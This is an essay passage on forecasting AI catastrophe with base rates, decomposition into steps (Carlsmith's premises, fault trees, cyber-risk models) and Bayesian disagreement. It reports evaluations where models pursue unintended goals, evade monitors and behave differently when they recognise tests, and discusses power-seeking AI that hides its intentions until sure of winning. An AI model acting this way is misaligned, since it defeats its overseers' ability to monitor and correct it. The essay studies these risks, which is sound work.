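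### When the new case is the only one of its kind

Before there is any outcome from superhuman AI to compare with the past, a method that learns the weight has nothing to learn from, and the forecaster's initial opinion about the weight stays as it was. That opinion can still be put to use. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the 100 inventions should count in full and 10% sure that they are irrelevant. With the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the estimate is

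$$0.9\times 0.5\%+0.1\times 50\%\approx 5.5\%$$

which is about eleven times the figure for someone who is certain that they count. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that they are irrelevant. With the Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior, the same doubt raises the estimate only from 0.09% to 0.18%. A confident belief that AI is an ordinary technology therefore gives much less reassurance to someone whose starting figure is high. (*From priors to performance* describes a similar mixture in medicine, which combines a prior built from earlier trials with a vague one in case the new trial turns out to be different.)

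A forecaster in this position can follow Ibrahim and colleagues, who recommend always showing the results for weights of 0 and 1 as well as any preferred weight. For the 100 inventions, the range is 0.09% to 1% with one prior and 0.5% to 50% with the other. The first range is narrow enough for many decisions, and a critic who rejects it has to dispute the prior, because every weight gives a result within it.

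The first superhuman AI would have a weight of 1. If each past invention has a weight of 0.01, one safe superhuman AI would be as informative as all 100 inventions together, and would lower the first prior's estimate from 25% to 17%. A forecaster who wants better evidence than the inventions provide before that AI is built has to find parts of the problem that have happened before.

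## Breaking an AI catastrophe into steps that have base rates

Nuclear engineers once faced a similar difficulty because there had been too few serious reactor accidents to estimate their rate directly. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) take inspiration from the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which split a catastrophic failure into smaller events, such as a pump stopping or a valve sticking, that were common enough to have known rates. The engineers combined these rates into a probability for the whole accident.

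A forecaster could try to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by breaking it into steps that have precedents. Nobody has ever lost control of superhuman AI, but companies have rushed products to market, machines have caused accidents, and managers have ignored known faults. If a catastrophe requires several such failures, the forecaster can look for the frequency of each one and multiply the frequencies.

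### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits one route to catastrophe into six premises and estimates the probability that all of them will come true by 2070. The route involves AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. The systems also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. These conditions are less demanding than superhuman AI. Each credence in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying the credences gives the probability that all six are true.

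| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
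| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth row is permanent loss of human control, and the product at that point is 5.4%. The last row adds only the question of whether losing control would also ruin humanity's long-term prospects.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10% without changing the six published figures. Small increases in those figures are enough to double the result. If both 65% figures rise to 75%, the 80% to 92%, and both 40% figures to 46%, the product is 10.4%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The estimate would vary less if some of the six figures came from counting past cases.

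### Which premises have a record behind them

Successive AI models provide a partial track record for the premise that people can build such systems. Someone who now considers this almost certain can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the final probability to 7.9%. History is also relevant to incentives, since firms usually build what they can sell. There are exceptions, and Carlsmith mentions that people have held back from cloning humans.

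The premise about a trillion dollars of damage involves deployment under competitive pressure, which has a long record in other industries. Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to use risky systems, and others to follow for fear of being left behind. A researcher could check how often this has happened by counting the drugs or cars that firms launched despite warnings from their own staff.

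The other is accidents and disasters, which are easier to count. Carlsmith cites costs of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for Chernobyl and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. Damage on this scale is rare.

How often people correct known faults matters for the premise that humanity loses power, because a trillion-dollar failure would be a very clear warning. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power, perhaps by more than was sensible. But NASA launched *Challenger* after engineers had warned about its seals, and Carlsmith cites the response to climate change as a reason for pessimism about international cooperation. Anyone counting such cases would have to be careful, because people remember faults that led to disaster more readily than faults that were quietly fixed.

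Each of these records has its own reference class problem, since AI companies may not behave like car makers. The problem is fairly mild, because the classes contain many cases and AI companies do belong to the general class of companies.

There is no comparable record for two of the premises. Nobody can count how often safe systems of this kind turned out to be much harder to build than flawed ones, and nobody has seen humanity lose power to anything. (The final premise is a moral judgement, so frequencies don't apply to it.)

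### The step that stays new

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the breakdown has only moved AI's novelty into the step where people lose control of a more capable system. Carlsmith's own account of the danger supports this. A power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to contain it, possibly with better plans than theirs, whereas radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist. How often people have contained ordinary accidents is therefore a poor guide to whether they would contain such a system.

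The unfamiliar step is the chance that humanity loses power. If a forecaster refuses to estimate it but accepts Carlsmith's other five figures, the final probability is still at most 12.8%. How far below that it falls depends on the missing estimate. An estimate of 1% gives a final probability of 0.13%, and 90% gives 11.6%.

Even that ceiling depends on Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems, which isn't based on an observed frequency either. If we use only the premises that we will be able to build such systems and will want to, the ceiling rises to 52%. This is far above the ceiling for asteroids, which is set by how rare large impacts are.

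A defender can split the unfamiliar step again, into whether anyone notices the problem, whether they agree to act, and whether they manage to shut the system down. People have done some of these things with weaker systems. But however finely we divide the step, some part will involve people opposing a system more capable than they are.

The critics are right that the steps can't supply a base rate for the whole catastrophe, but breaking it into steps still helps show where people disagree. Two people who put the risk at 1% and 10% may agree about companies, accidents and incentives, and disagree only about whether humanity could recover from a very large failure.

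### Errors in multiplying the steps

In 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which implies an overall chance of about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that Silver probably judged the later stages by what he believed at the start, when he should have imagined a world in which Trump had already survived the earlier ones.

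The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI to hide a fault during testing, its developer to deploy it, and people to fail to regain control. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that such systems are hard to control. Each step has an 80% chance of happening if they are and a 10% chance if they aren't, so each step considered separately has a 45% chance.

| Step | Considered separately | Given the earlier steps |
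|---|---|---|
| The AI hides a fault | 45% | 45% |
| The developer deploys it | 45% | 72% |
| People fail to regain control | 45% | 79% |
| All three | 9% | 26% |

The last column is correct, because each step that happens is evidence that the systems are hard to control. We can check the total directly:

$$0.5\times 0.8^3+0.5\times 0.1^3\approx 0.26$$

Multiplying the separate figures gives barely a third of this. Correlation can also make the combined probability lower than that product. If an early failure frightens governments into acting, later failures become less likely than their separate base rates.

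Base rates make this error more tempting because a forecaster usually takes each one from a different set of records. For example, the share of faults that companies fail to correct may be quite different among all known faults than among those that testing missed.

Carlsmith's arithmetic avoids this error because each credence is conditional on the earlier premises, though he admits that people may find it hard to imagine having learned that those premises are true. Another remedy is to include the common cause in the model, as with the difficulty of control in the example. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, also suggest cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how events affect one another's chances. This soon becomes laborious because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, five quantities form ten pairs and ten form forty-five. They report that most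 current models assume independence.

Adding premises tends to lower the product of their probabilities even when the event is no less likely. If ten steps each have a 97% chance, all ten happen 74% of the time. A forecaster who gives each step only 80%, because they are uneasy about going higher, would put the total at 11%. Observed frequencies help because a forecaster can comfortably give a step 97% if it happened in 97 of 100 past cases.

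To check for this effect, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. He also wrote a version about avoiding catastrophe, but its six figures are 100% minus the originals, so it shows little beyond his consistency. He acknowledges that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Shortening the list can also make it harder to see that a single premise requires several things to happen.

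Conversely, a single chain of premises leaves out every other route to the same outcome. Carlsmith therefore treats his figure as a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, since someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. He also leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power.

If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

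$$1-\prod_{k}(1-P_k)$$

where $P_k$ is the probability of route k. Adding three routes at 2% each to Carlsmith's 5% gives 10.6%. The increase would be smaller if the routes tended to occur together. A long list of routes can also exaggerate the risk, because people are as reluctant to write down tiny probabilities as very high ones. Twenty far-fetched routes at 1% each add up to 18%.

### A fault tree without numbers

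A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to its causes and can show several routes to it at once. An AND gate means that everything below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one thing below it is enough.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. They put six conditions under AND gates:

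- It is possible for an AI to reach that level by improving itself.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't adopt safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

The tree shows where people could intervene. Barrett and Baum mention, for example, restrictions built into the AI and other AIs that keep it in check, either of which could prevent the catastrophe by making containment succeed. They also assume, for the sake of analysis, that an AI with the power to dominate the world is not a catastrophe unless it causes one. Their final event is therefore narrower than permanent loss of human control.

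They gave the conditions no probabilities, because many were highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. This seems sensible, because hardly any of the six has a relevant frequency. For example, there is no record of attempts to deter a superhuman AI comparable to the pump failure rates that reactor engineers could look up.

Koessler and Schuett suspect that fault trees alone are too simple for AI catastrophes, which would involve politics and economics as well as faulty parts. Barrett and Baum's tree also covers only AI that improves itself, so it omits catastrophes involving systems that people improved gradually.

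### Starting from harms that already happen

More recent risk models begin with harms that have base rates and ask how far AI changes them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method of this kind for SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks. For a cyberattack, they estimate the expected damage in a year as

$$N\times a\times p\times d$$

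where N is the number of attackers, a is the number of attempts each makes, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the damage from a success. They first estimate these without AI, from historical rates and case studies. Then they ask experts how each would change if attackers had an AI that could do tasks of a given difficulty.

Suppose that 100 groups each attack ten firms a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attacks and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $32 million. The experts have to estimate only those two changes, because the other figures come from records of past attacks.

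*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. The team split each attack's chance of success into stages, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small firms, discussed their answers and then estimated again. For all nine risk models, the team used a language model to simulate five experts.

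In seven of the nine models, the AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage. The apparent decreases in the other two came partly from the simulated experts, whose ranges were narrower than the original data supported. On the ransomware model that both groups assessed, human and simulated experts largely agreed about probabilities but not about quantities such as the number of attackers. Human estimates of the total increase were sometimes more than ten times higher than the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

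Even the starting figures are uncertain, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. But people who know the field can recognise a bad estimate. While developing the method, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a security expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. Probably no one would catch a similar change to Carlsmith's 40% for humanity losing power.

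The method has less data to draw on in other fields. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyberattacks, where experts can consult decades of incident data, with biological attacks, where they must mostly reason about events that haven't occurred. Loss of control is even harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it has no baseline without AI, but they believe their method could still apply because the event has an actor, a series of steps and measurable harm. Those features would help someone build the model but wouldn't provide the numbers, and experts can't estimate how much AI multiplies a risk that wouldn't exist without it.

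These models also leave out some routes to harm. Such a model would normally include an allowance for unlisted causes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. The models also give more weight to attacks that have been common in the past. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report a concern that many current models give only lower bounds on risk for this reason. A lower bound can help a company decide which defence to improve first, but it can't show that a system is safe.

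### Measured misbehaviour as a component rate

Tests of AI systems could supply some of the missing frequencies. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They scored each model on whether it pursues goals that people didn't intend, can do serious harm, and can evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, on the grounds that loss of control requires all three.

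To test whether a model's total score predicts failures, Huang and colleagues ran the models through 400 simulated cases, with 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved a harmful objective and a monitor missed it. The correlation between a model's total score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Capability alone didn't explain the results. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its greater ability to evade monitoring.

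This is good evidence that separate tests can identify the riskier models. A high correlation shows that the scores put the models in roughly the right order, but not how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. It therefore doesn't justify using a failure rate in place of one of Carlsmith's credences, such as the one about deployed systems seeking power.

To estimate how often a model will misbehave in real use, we would also need to know how often real situations resemble the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations designed to tempt it. If one real task in a million resembles those situations, and people give the model a billion tasks a day, it will misbehave about 100 times a day. If only one task in a billion does, it will misbehave about once every ten days. Companies could narrow this uncertainty by searching records of real use for similar situations, though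 they would miss any misbehaviour that their monitors had missed.

The 400 test cases are also closer to 20 independent observations, because the 20 variations of each scenario differ only in surface details. Anyone who generalises from them must judge that real situations are exchangeable with the scenarios, but the researchers chose those scenarios because they were dangerous.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which Jackson and colleagues list among experts' concerns about such evaluations. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its measured failure rate will be too low. The measured rate could also be too high, because Huang and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model, as the monitor. A company with a better monitor would catch some of the behaviour that GPT-4.1 missed.

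More realistic scenarios and better monitors would reduce these problems, and the tests might then give a fair estimate of how often AI systems try to escape supervision. They still wouldn't show how often people fail to regain control of a more capable system. Nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, so Huang and colleagues ran their simulations in contained environments, where they could always stop a test.

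## How analogies and base rates perform on cases called unique

When a step in a forecast has no record of its own, the forecaster can give up or use loosely similar cases. Researchers have tested how well such comparisons work in business and politics, where people often say that their own case is unique. Defenders of the outside view can argue that if loose comparisons beat people's judgement about those cases, forecasters should use them for AI too.

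### Adjusting a base rate for an unusual case

After Kahneman's textbook team heard how similar teams had fared, Fox ranked it slightly below average, which gave it little reason to expect a better result. The team carried on anyway, and nobody ever used the finished book. This is one case, and its reference class was easy to find. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes Kahneman as calling the class "pretty obvious" for a curriculum. He was less sure about films, where the class might be the director's earlier work or similar films in general.

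Lovallo and Kahneman's method allows for a case's special features. The forecaster makes an intuitive prediction g and moves it towards the class average m, moving it further if such predictions are unreliable. If r is the correlation between past predictions and results, the estimate is

$$m + r\,(g-m)$$

Suppose similar films earned $40 million on average, the forecaster expects $95 million, and r is 0.6. The estimate is then $73 million. (Lovallo and Kahneman's own sum, which *The outside view* reproduces, gives $62 million because it multiplies the wrong part of the gap by 0.6. By their sum, a perfectly reliable forecaster would have to ignore their own prediction.)

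Nobody has a record from which to calculate r for AI catastrophe. If forecasters' intuitions about it have no predictive value, r is zero and the formula gives the class average, which is useful only if the class is well chosen.

People also find it hard to stick to a base rate when they know one. In an experiment by Freymuth and Ronan, participants chose a treatment for a made-up disease after seeing its success rate and one patient's story. When a treatment worked 90% of the time, 90% of participants chose it if the story ended well, but only 39% did if it ended badly. When a treatment worked only 30% of the time, a happy story raised the share choosing it from 7% to 78%. This is a good reason to distrust a single vivid case, such as the Mamluk coup, when a success rate is available, but it doesn't help us decide what to do when there isn't one.

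### Eight disguised conflicts

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) tested analogies on real disputes. They emailed experts disguised descriptions of eight conflicts, including a nurses' pay claim, a hostile takeover bid and a stand-off between two countries over a dam. For each conflict, the experts had to predict which of three to six possible outcomes had occurred.

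Some experts used their judgement alone. Others listed similar conflicts, rated the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and matched each one's outcome to one of the options. The researchers then used the outcome of each expert's most similar case as the forecast, a procedure they call structured analogies.

| How the forecast was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | 32% |
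| The expert's own prediction after listing analogies | 42% |
| Outcome of the expert's closest analogy | 46% |
| The same, for experts with only one analogy | 38% |
| The same, for experts with two or more | 56% |

Structured analogies did better than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. In the nurses' dispute, unaided experts were right 73% of the time and structured analogies 57%. For the takeover, both methods did much worse than chance. With only eight conflicts, structured analogies' average advantage of 14 percentage points is uncertain.

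The rule also did better than the experts who supplied the analogies. In 22 cases, experts made a prediction that contradicted their own analogies. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

The forecasts in the last two rows of the table use only the closest analogy, so they don't show that combining several helps. When Green and Armstrong pooled all the analogies, with or without similarity weights, accuracy fell to 39% or 40%. Knowing several cases may help because the best of them is likely to be a closer match. The experts who could list several may also have been better at the task for other reasons, since nobody assigned them at random. General experience doesn't seem to be one of those reasons, because experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest.

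Some experts couldn't think of any analogy, and their unaided predictions were right 34% of the time. But for each of the eight conflicts, other experts thought of at least two. So an expert's failure to recall a precedent doesn't show that none exists. Experts' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that when experts predicted conflicts without help, their high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41%.

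### Films and investments

The evidence for weighting several cases is better when the forecast is a quantity, such as a film's revenue. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) describes a method called similarity-based forecasting, which weights past results by similarity, much as Gilboa and colleagues proposed for Mary's operation.

*Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013) describes a test on 19 widely released films. Ordinary filmgoers read a short summary of each film's plot, stars and other main features, and rated its similarity to earlier films. Forecasts weighted by these ratings were, on average, twice as accurate as forecasts based on expert opinion and standard regression. They were especially good at identifying films that would earn little.

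The filmgoers didn't need to know why films succeed, so the method may also help people who lack a theory of AI catastrophe. But the filmgoers had seen many films and could rely on some sense of which similarities affect ticket sales. Nobody has comparable experience with superhuman AI. The method would also underestimate a film that broke the record, as any average of past results would.

Lovallo and colleagues also studied private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies, and found that a reference class worked better than a few analogies the investor already knew. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise of this kind, in which a team's median forecast for one investment was a return of about 50%. The team then filled in a table of similar investments and saw that its forecast was more than double what the closest ones had returned. That was a good reason to check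 the forecast, but the article doesn't report how the investment turned out.

Not every test has favoured analogies. Green and Armstrong cite a 1993 study that used past cases to forecast sales during promotions of two products. The forecasts were no more accurate than those of an expert buyer.

### Managers who think their project is unique

*Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) examined people who think their case is hard to compare with others, whereas the other studies examined whether comparisons improve forecasts. The researchers interviewed the leaders of 219 completed IT projects that cost between $77,000 and $4.5 billion. The leaders rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore difficult to compare.

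Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point on the scale was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun. In the fitted model, a project rated 10 had a 37% chance of going at least 76% over budget, compared with 1% for a project rated 1. (The printed coefficients give about 30%, not 37%.) Ratings had no significant link with delays or with the benefits projects delivered, although fewer projects had data on these.

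Flyvbjerg and colleagues then looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated 7 or higher. They found a similar project in the same organisation or industry for every one. *The Uniqueness Trap*, their version for managers, gives the example of a Czech warehouse system rated 10. The company had already installed the same software at nearly 1,000 other sites, but the manager considered the project unique because it was the first in the Czech Republic.

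This is strong evidence that managers claim uniqueness too readily, but weaker evidence that believing a project is unique causes overruns, because the interviews took place after the projects had finished. A manager who has gone far over budget has a motive to say that no other project was comparable. According to the working paper, its statistics can't rule this out, although *The Uniqueness Trap* calls the bias the cause.

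The managers may also have been partly right. Projects they rated as more unique tended to have more complex processing, more unknowns in the design and more changes in what the client wanted. A project can have a precedent and still differ from it in ways that make it harder.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and say that perceived and actual uniqueness are uncorrelated. But they checked only the projects rated as highly unique, and judged that none of them were unique. Nobody can calculate the correlation without some projects that really were unique.

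The study didn't test whether an outside view would have helped, either. Interviewers asked whether anyone had compared the business case with the organisation's past projects, but the paper doesn't list the answer among the characteristics strongly correlated with perceived uniqueness or include it in the final model of extreme overruns. The proposed explanation, that these managers failed to learn from other projects, may be true, but the study provides little direct evidence for it.

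### Carrying the results over to AI

We could treat the 59 projects as a reference class for claims of uniqueness, as Hanson suggested for unprecedented events. None of the 59 claims was right, so the formula that Freitas-Groff uses for inventions gives a 1 in 120 chance that the next claim is right. But applying this figure to AI assumes that people who call AI unprecedented judge uniqueness no better than managers of warehouse software do. The Czech manager hadn't asked colleagues at headquarters, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor considered several proposed precedents for AI and gave reasons for rejecting them.

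*The Outside View's Domain* mocks this kind of step in an imaginary dialogue. Plato argues that life and death must produce each other because sleeping and waking do. When his companion objects that the two cases are different, Plato replies that research has shown the outside view predicts better. The joke is fair, since success with one kind of comparison doesn't make every comparison good.

There are also reasons to expect analogies and base rates to work less well for AI. Forecasts about films, investments and IT projects could draw on many similar completed cases, with outcomes people could count or measure. Cost overruns are common, so the record includes many good and bad results, whereas the record of past inventions includes no human extinctions.

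The outside view also helps with projects because planners' errors usually go in a known direction. Flyvbjerg's earlier work found that rail projects typically cost 44% more than forecast, and that forecasts usually overestimated demand. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, argued that planners were not only optimistic but also deliberately "cooked" forecasts to get projects started, and found that political explanations fitted the data best. Past results correct for both dishonesty and optimism because they show what projects actually cost. With AI catastrophe, we don't know whether forecasters tend to guess too high or too low, so we don't know which way to correct their estimates.

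In *The Outside View isn't magic*, Armstrong accepts one use of the outside view across very different subjects, which is to expose human biases. For example, doctors were educated and authoritative for most of history but useless or worse, so education and authority alone are poor reasons to trust a prediction. This use carries over to AI more easily than a base rate does, because people who forecast AI have much the same weaknesses as other forecasters.

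Tetlock's early research gives another reason to distrust unaided experts. Mauboussin and Callahan (2023), in *Pattern Recognition*, report that Tetlock collected 28,000 political and economic predictions from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003. The experts did little better than chance and usually worse than simple extrapolation. They often relied on causal hunches that made a particular scenario easy to imagine. Someone who predicts AI catastrophe from a vivid story, or dismisses it because they can't imagine one, may be making the same mistake. But extrapolation needs a series of past values, and none exists for loss of control to superhuman AI.

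Even the successful experiments show only that one method is more accurate than another. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, against 32% for unaided judgement, but that still means they were wrong more often than right. The result is a good reason to prefer analogies to guessing, but a method can beat guessing and still not be reliable enough to justify restricting what people do, which is the standard Narayanan and Kapoor apply.

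### Cases that really were new

Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they have asked hundreds of managers for an example of a truly unique project, and nobody has given a convincing one. Even the Apollo moon landings relied on knowledge from hundreds of earlier spaceflights. But almost anything resembles something else, so very little would count as unique by this test. Superhuman AI wouldn't either, because it would be a technology, and we would still have to ask how much we could learn about it from other technologies.

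A better example for AI is Sweden's plan to close its nuclear power stations. When an official tried to estimate the cost around 2004, no country had carried out a planned closure of a whole nuclear fleet. Consultants had estimated a lower risk of cost overruns than for road and rail projects. The official thought this absurd, because closing the stations would take much longer than building roads or railways, and people had much less experience of doing it. He proposed using the transport figures as a minimum and charging the nuclear industry accordingly until better data arrived.

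This is a sensible way to use a loose reference class, because the official needed only a reason to think the new case was riskier than the old ones. Anna and Ben disagree about whether AI is riskier than past technologies. Sweden could also raise the charges later if they proved too low, but nobody could correct an underestimate after human extinction. The example doesn't show that the method was accurate, since the work will take decades.

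McKinsey Quarterly argues that even ground-breaking innovations have a reference class, and gives the example of the CT scanner. The music company EMI developed the scanner in the 1970s but had little experience selling medical equipment. Competitors with established sales networks overtook EMI, which left the market at a loss. Even though the scanner was new, the record of other companies entering unfamiliar markets might have been a useful guide to EMI's prospects. It would have been much less useful for predicting what the scanner would do for medicine. Similarly, past product launches may help us predict how AI companies will behave, but not whether people could control superhuman AI.

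None of these experiments separates cases that were really new from cases that only seemed new. A researcher could do this by asking independent judges to rate the novelty of many cases before the outcomes are known. If analogies had less of an advantage over unaided judgement in more novel cases, that would support Yudkowsky's doubts about using analogies for AI.

Forecasting tournaments could supply such cases, although the extinction questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament haven't reached their deadlines. In one recent case with a known outcome, forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of 2026, and it solved one. People had solved one of the seven problems in the roughly 26 years since the prizes began, which suggests a base rate of about 2% for half a year, so the forecasters' estimate was already above the base rate.

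A single surprise doesn't show that 5% was unreasonable. But the 2% figure came from a period when people solved the problems without much help from machines. It was a poor guide to 2026 because the process that produced solutions had changed, even though the problems were the same.

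## Whether evidence can bring different starting points together

Once AI had solved a Millennium Problem, anyone who had started from the 2% base rate could revise it. If later evidence overrode a poorly chosen starting figure for AI catastrophe in the same way, that figure would do little harm, and people who began with different reference classes would reach roughly the same answer.

### How far shared evidence moves two people

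Freitas-Groff's two overall averages for human extinction from AI by 2070 were about 0.03% and 4%. Suppose Anna starts with the first, Ben starts with the second, and both see the same new evidence. Each multiplies their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if AI will cause extinction than if it won't. With a ratio of 1,000, Anna's odds rise from 0.0003 to 0.3, which is a probability of 23%. Ben's odds rise from 0.042 to 42, which is a probability of 98%.

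| Likelihood ratio | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 29% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 99.98% |

Ben's odds are about 139 times Anna's in every row. The two agree only once the evidence is strong enough to make both nearly certain, and before that the gap between their percentages grows. A ratio of 1,000 would take about ten independent observations, each twice as probable if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Reassuring evidence brings them together sooner for practical purposes. A ratio of one in a thousand lowers Ben's figure to 0.004%, and few decisions would depend on how much lower Anna's was.

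David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that shared data can eventually overcome different priors. In the version in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), two people agree on what each hypothesis predicts but not on how probable the hypotheses are. If they also agree on which possibilities have zero probability, their forecasts of future events become almost identical as the data accumulate. For example, two people who watch enough tosses of a coin will agree about its bias. *Change My View?* (2026) reports that the philosophers Nielsen and Stewart call the general hope that shared evidence will produce agreement the "optimistic thesis" about learning. But the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes, and it assumes an endless supply of data, which human extinction would cut off.

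### Why safe years may settle nothing

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, the February 2026 LessWrong post that contrasted AI with asteroids, argues that the data about AI can't bring different starting points together as the coin tosses do. Suppose the fearful theory is that AI becomes deadly only when it is far more capable than people. Another year without a catastrophe fits that theory about as well as it fits the hopeful one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and Anna's and Ben's probabilities barely change.

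The post argues that the many moderate theories between the two extremes need not steady the estimate, because people's basic concepts make whole groups of theories look simple, and therefore probable, from the start. Suppose one group of theories implies a 50% risk and another implies 1%. Someone who gives the first group 90% of their credence gets a total risk of about 45%, while someone who gives it 10% gets about 6%. Safe years do not change either person's weights.

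The two sides may also interpret the same event in opposite ways. In the post's example, a new AI model finds a large number of zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack software through flaws the software's makers don't know about. A fearful observer concludes that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control it, while a hopeful one thinks the warning will push governments to regulate before anything worse happens.

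People can reason correctly and still split like this. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) reports a proof that, under a precise definition of moving apart, the same evidence can't push two Bayesians apart if they are unsure about only one thing. They can move apart if they are also unsure about something else that affects how they read the evidence. Suppose two forecasters put the risk at 2% if governments regulate AI firmly and 20% if they don't. Both think the two cases are equally likely, so they start with an overall estimate of 11%. After the exploits, both raise the 20% to 30%. One now thinks firm regulation is 90% likely and lowers their overall estimate to 4.8%, while the other still thinks it is 50% likely and raises theirs to 16%.

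The post models a long series of such events as a random walk. Suppose each event either halves or doubles the ratio between Anna's and Ben's odds, and a share q of events doubles it. The average number of events before they agree is then about

$$\frac{\log_2 139}{1-2q}$$

They need about seven events to reach agreement if none drives them apart, 36 if 40% do, and 356 if 49% do. If more than half do, they will probably never agree. The post concludes that agreement would come far too late to matter for policy, but that is true only if q, the share of events that drive them apart, is close to or above one half, and the post does not measure q.

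A separate argument is that nobody can confirm a permanent loss of humanity's potential by watching for any finite time, because people might recover after the watching stops. The post proves, under some technical assumptions, that any rule for sorting possible futures within a finite time will misjudge some of them. In practice, forecasters can ask instead about a loss of control that lasts a hundred years, and most of the disagreement between Anna and Ben would remain.

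### Theories that differ about smaller events

The post also says that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged, but that holds only for a theory that gives catastrophe almost no chance in those years. If a theory gives superhuman AI a 1% chance per year of killing everyone, it implies about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. Anyone alive at the end would then have good reason to drop the theory, unless survivors should discount their own survival as evidence.

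The theories may also disagree about lesser events, which would be more useful to people living now. Someone who thinks AI systems tend to seek power should expect some of them to make clumsy attempts before any can succeed. Someone who thinks designers have the problem under control should expect few attempts, and fewer as the methods improve. How often such attempts occurred over a decade would then favour one theory over the other.

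This reply doesn't work against every theory of AI danger. If a capable AI would behave well until it was sure of winning, both sides should expect a good record, so seeing one would do little to bring their estimates together.

The post itself proposes a similar remedy. It suggests that people with rival estimates agree in advance on an observable event that must come before a catastrophe, such as an AI illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on whether that event should raise or lower their estimates. The dispute is therefore partly about a factual question, which is whether people who disagree about extinction also disagree about anything they could check sooner.

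### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

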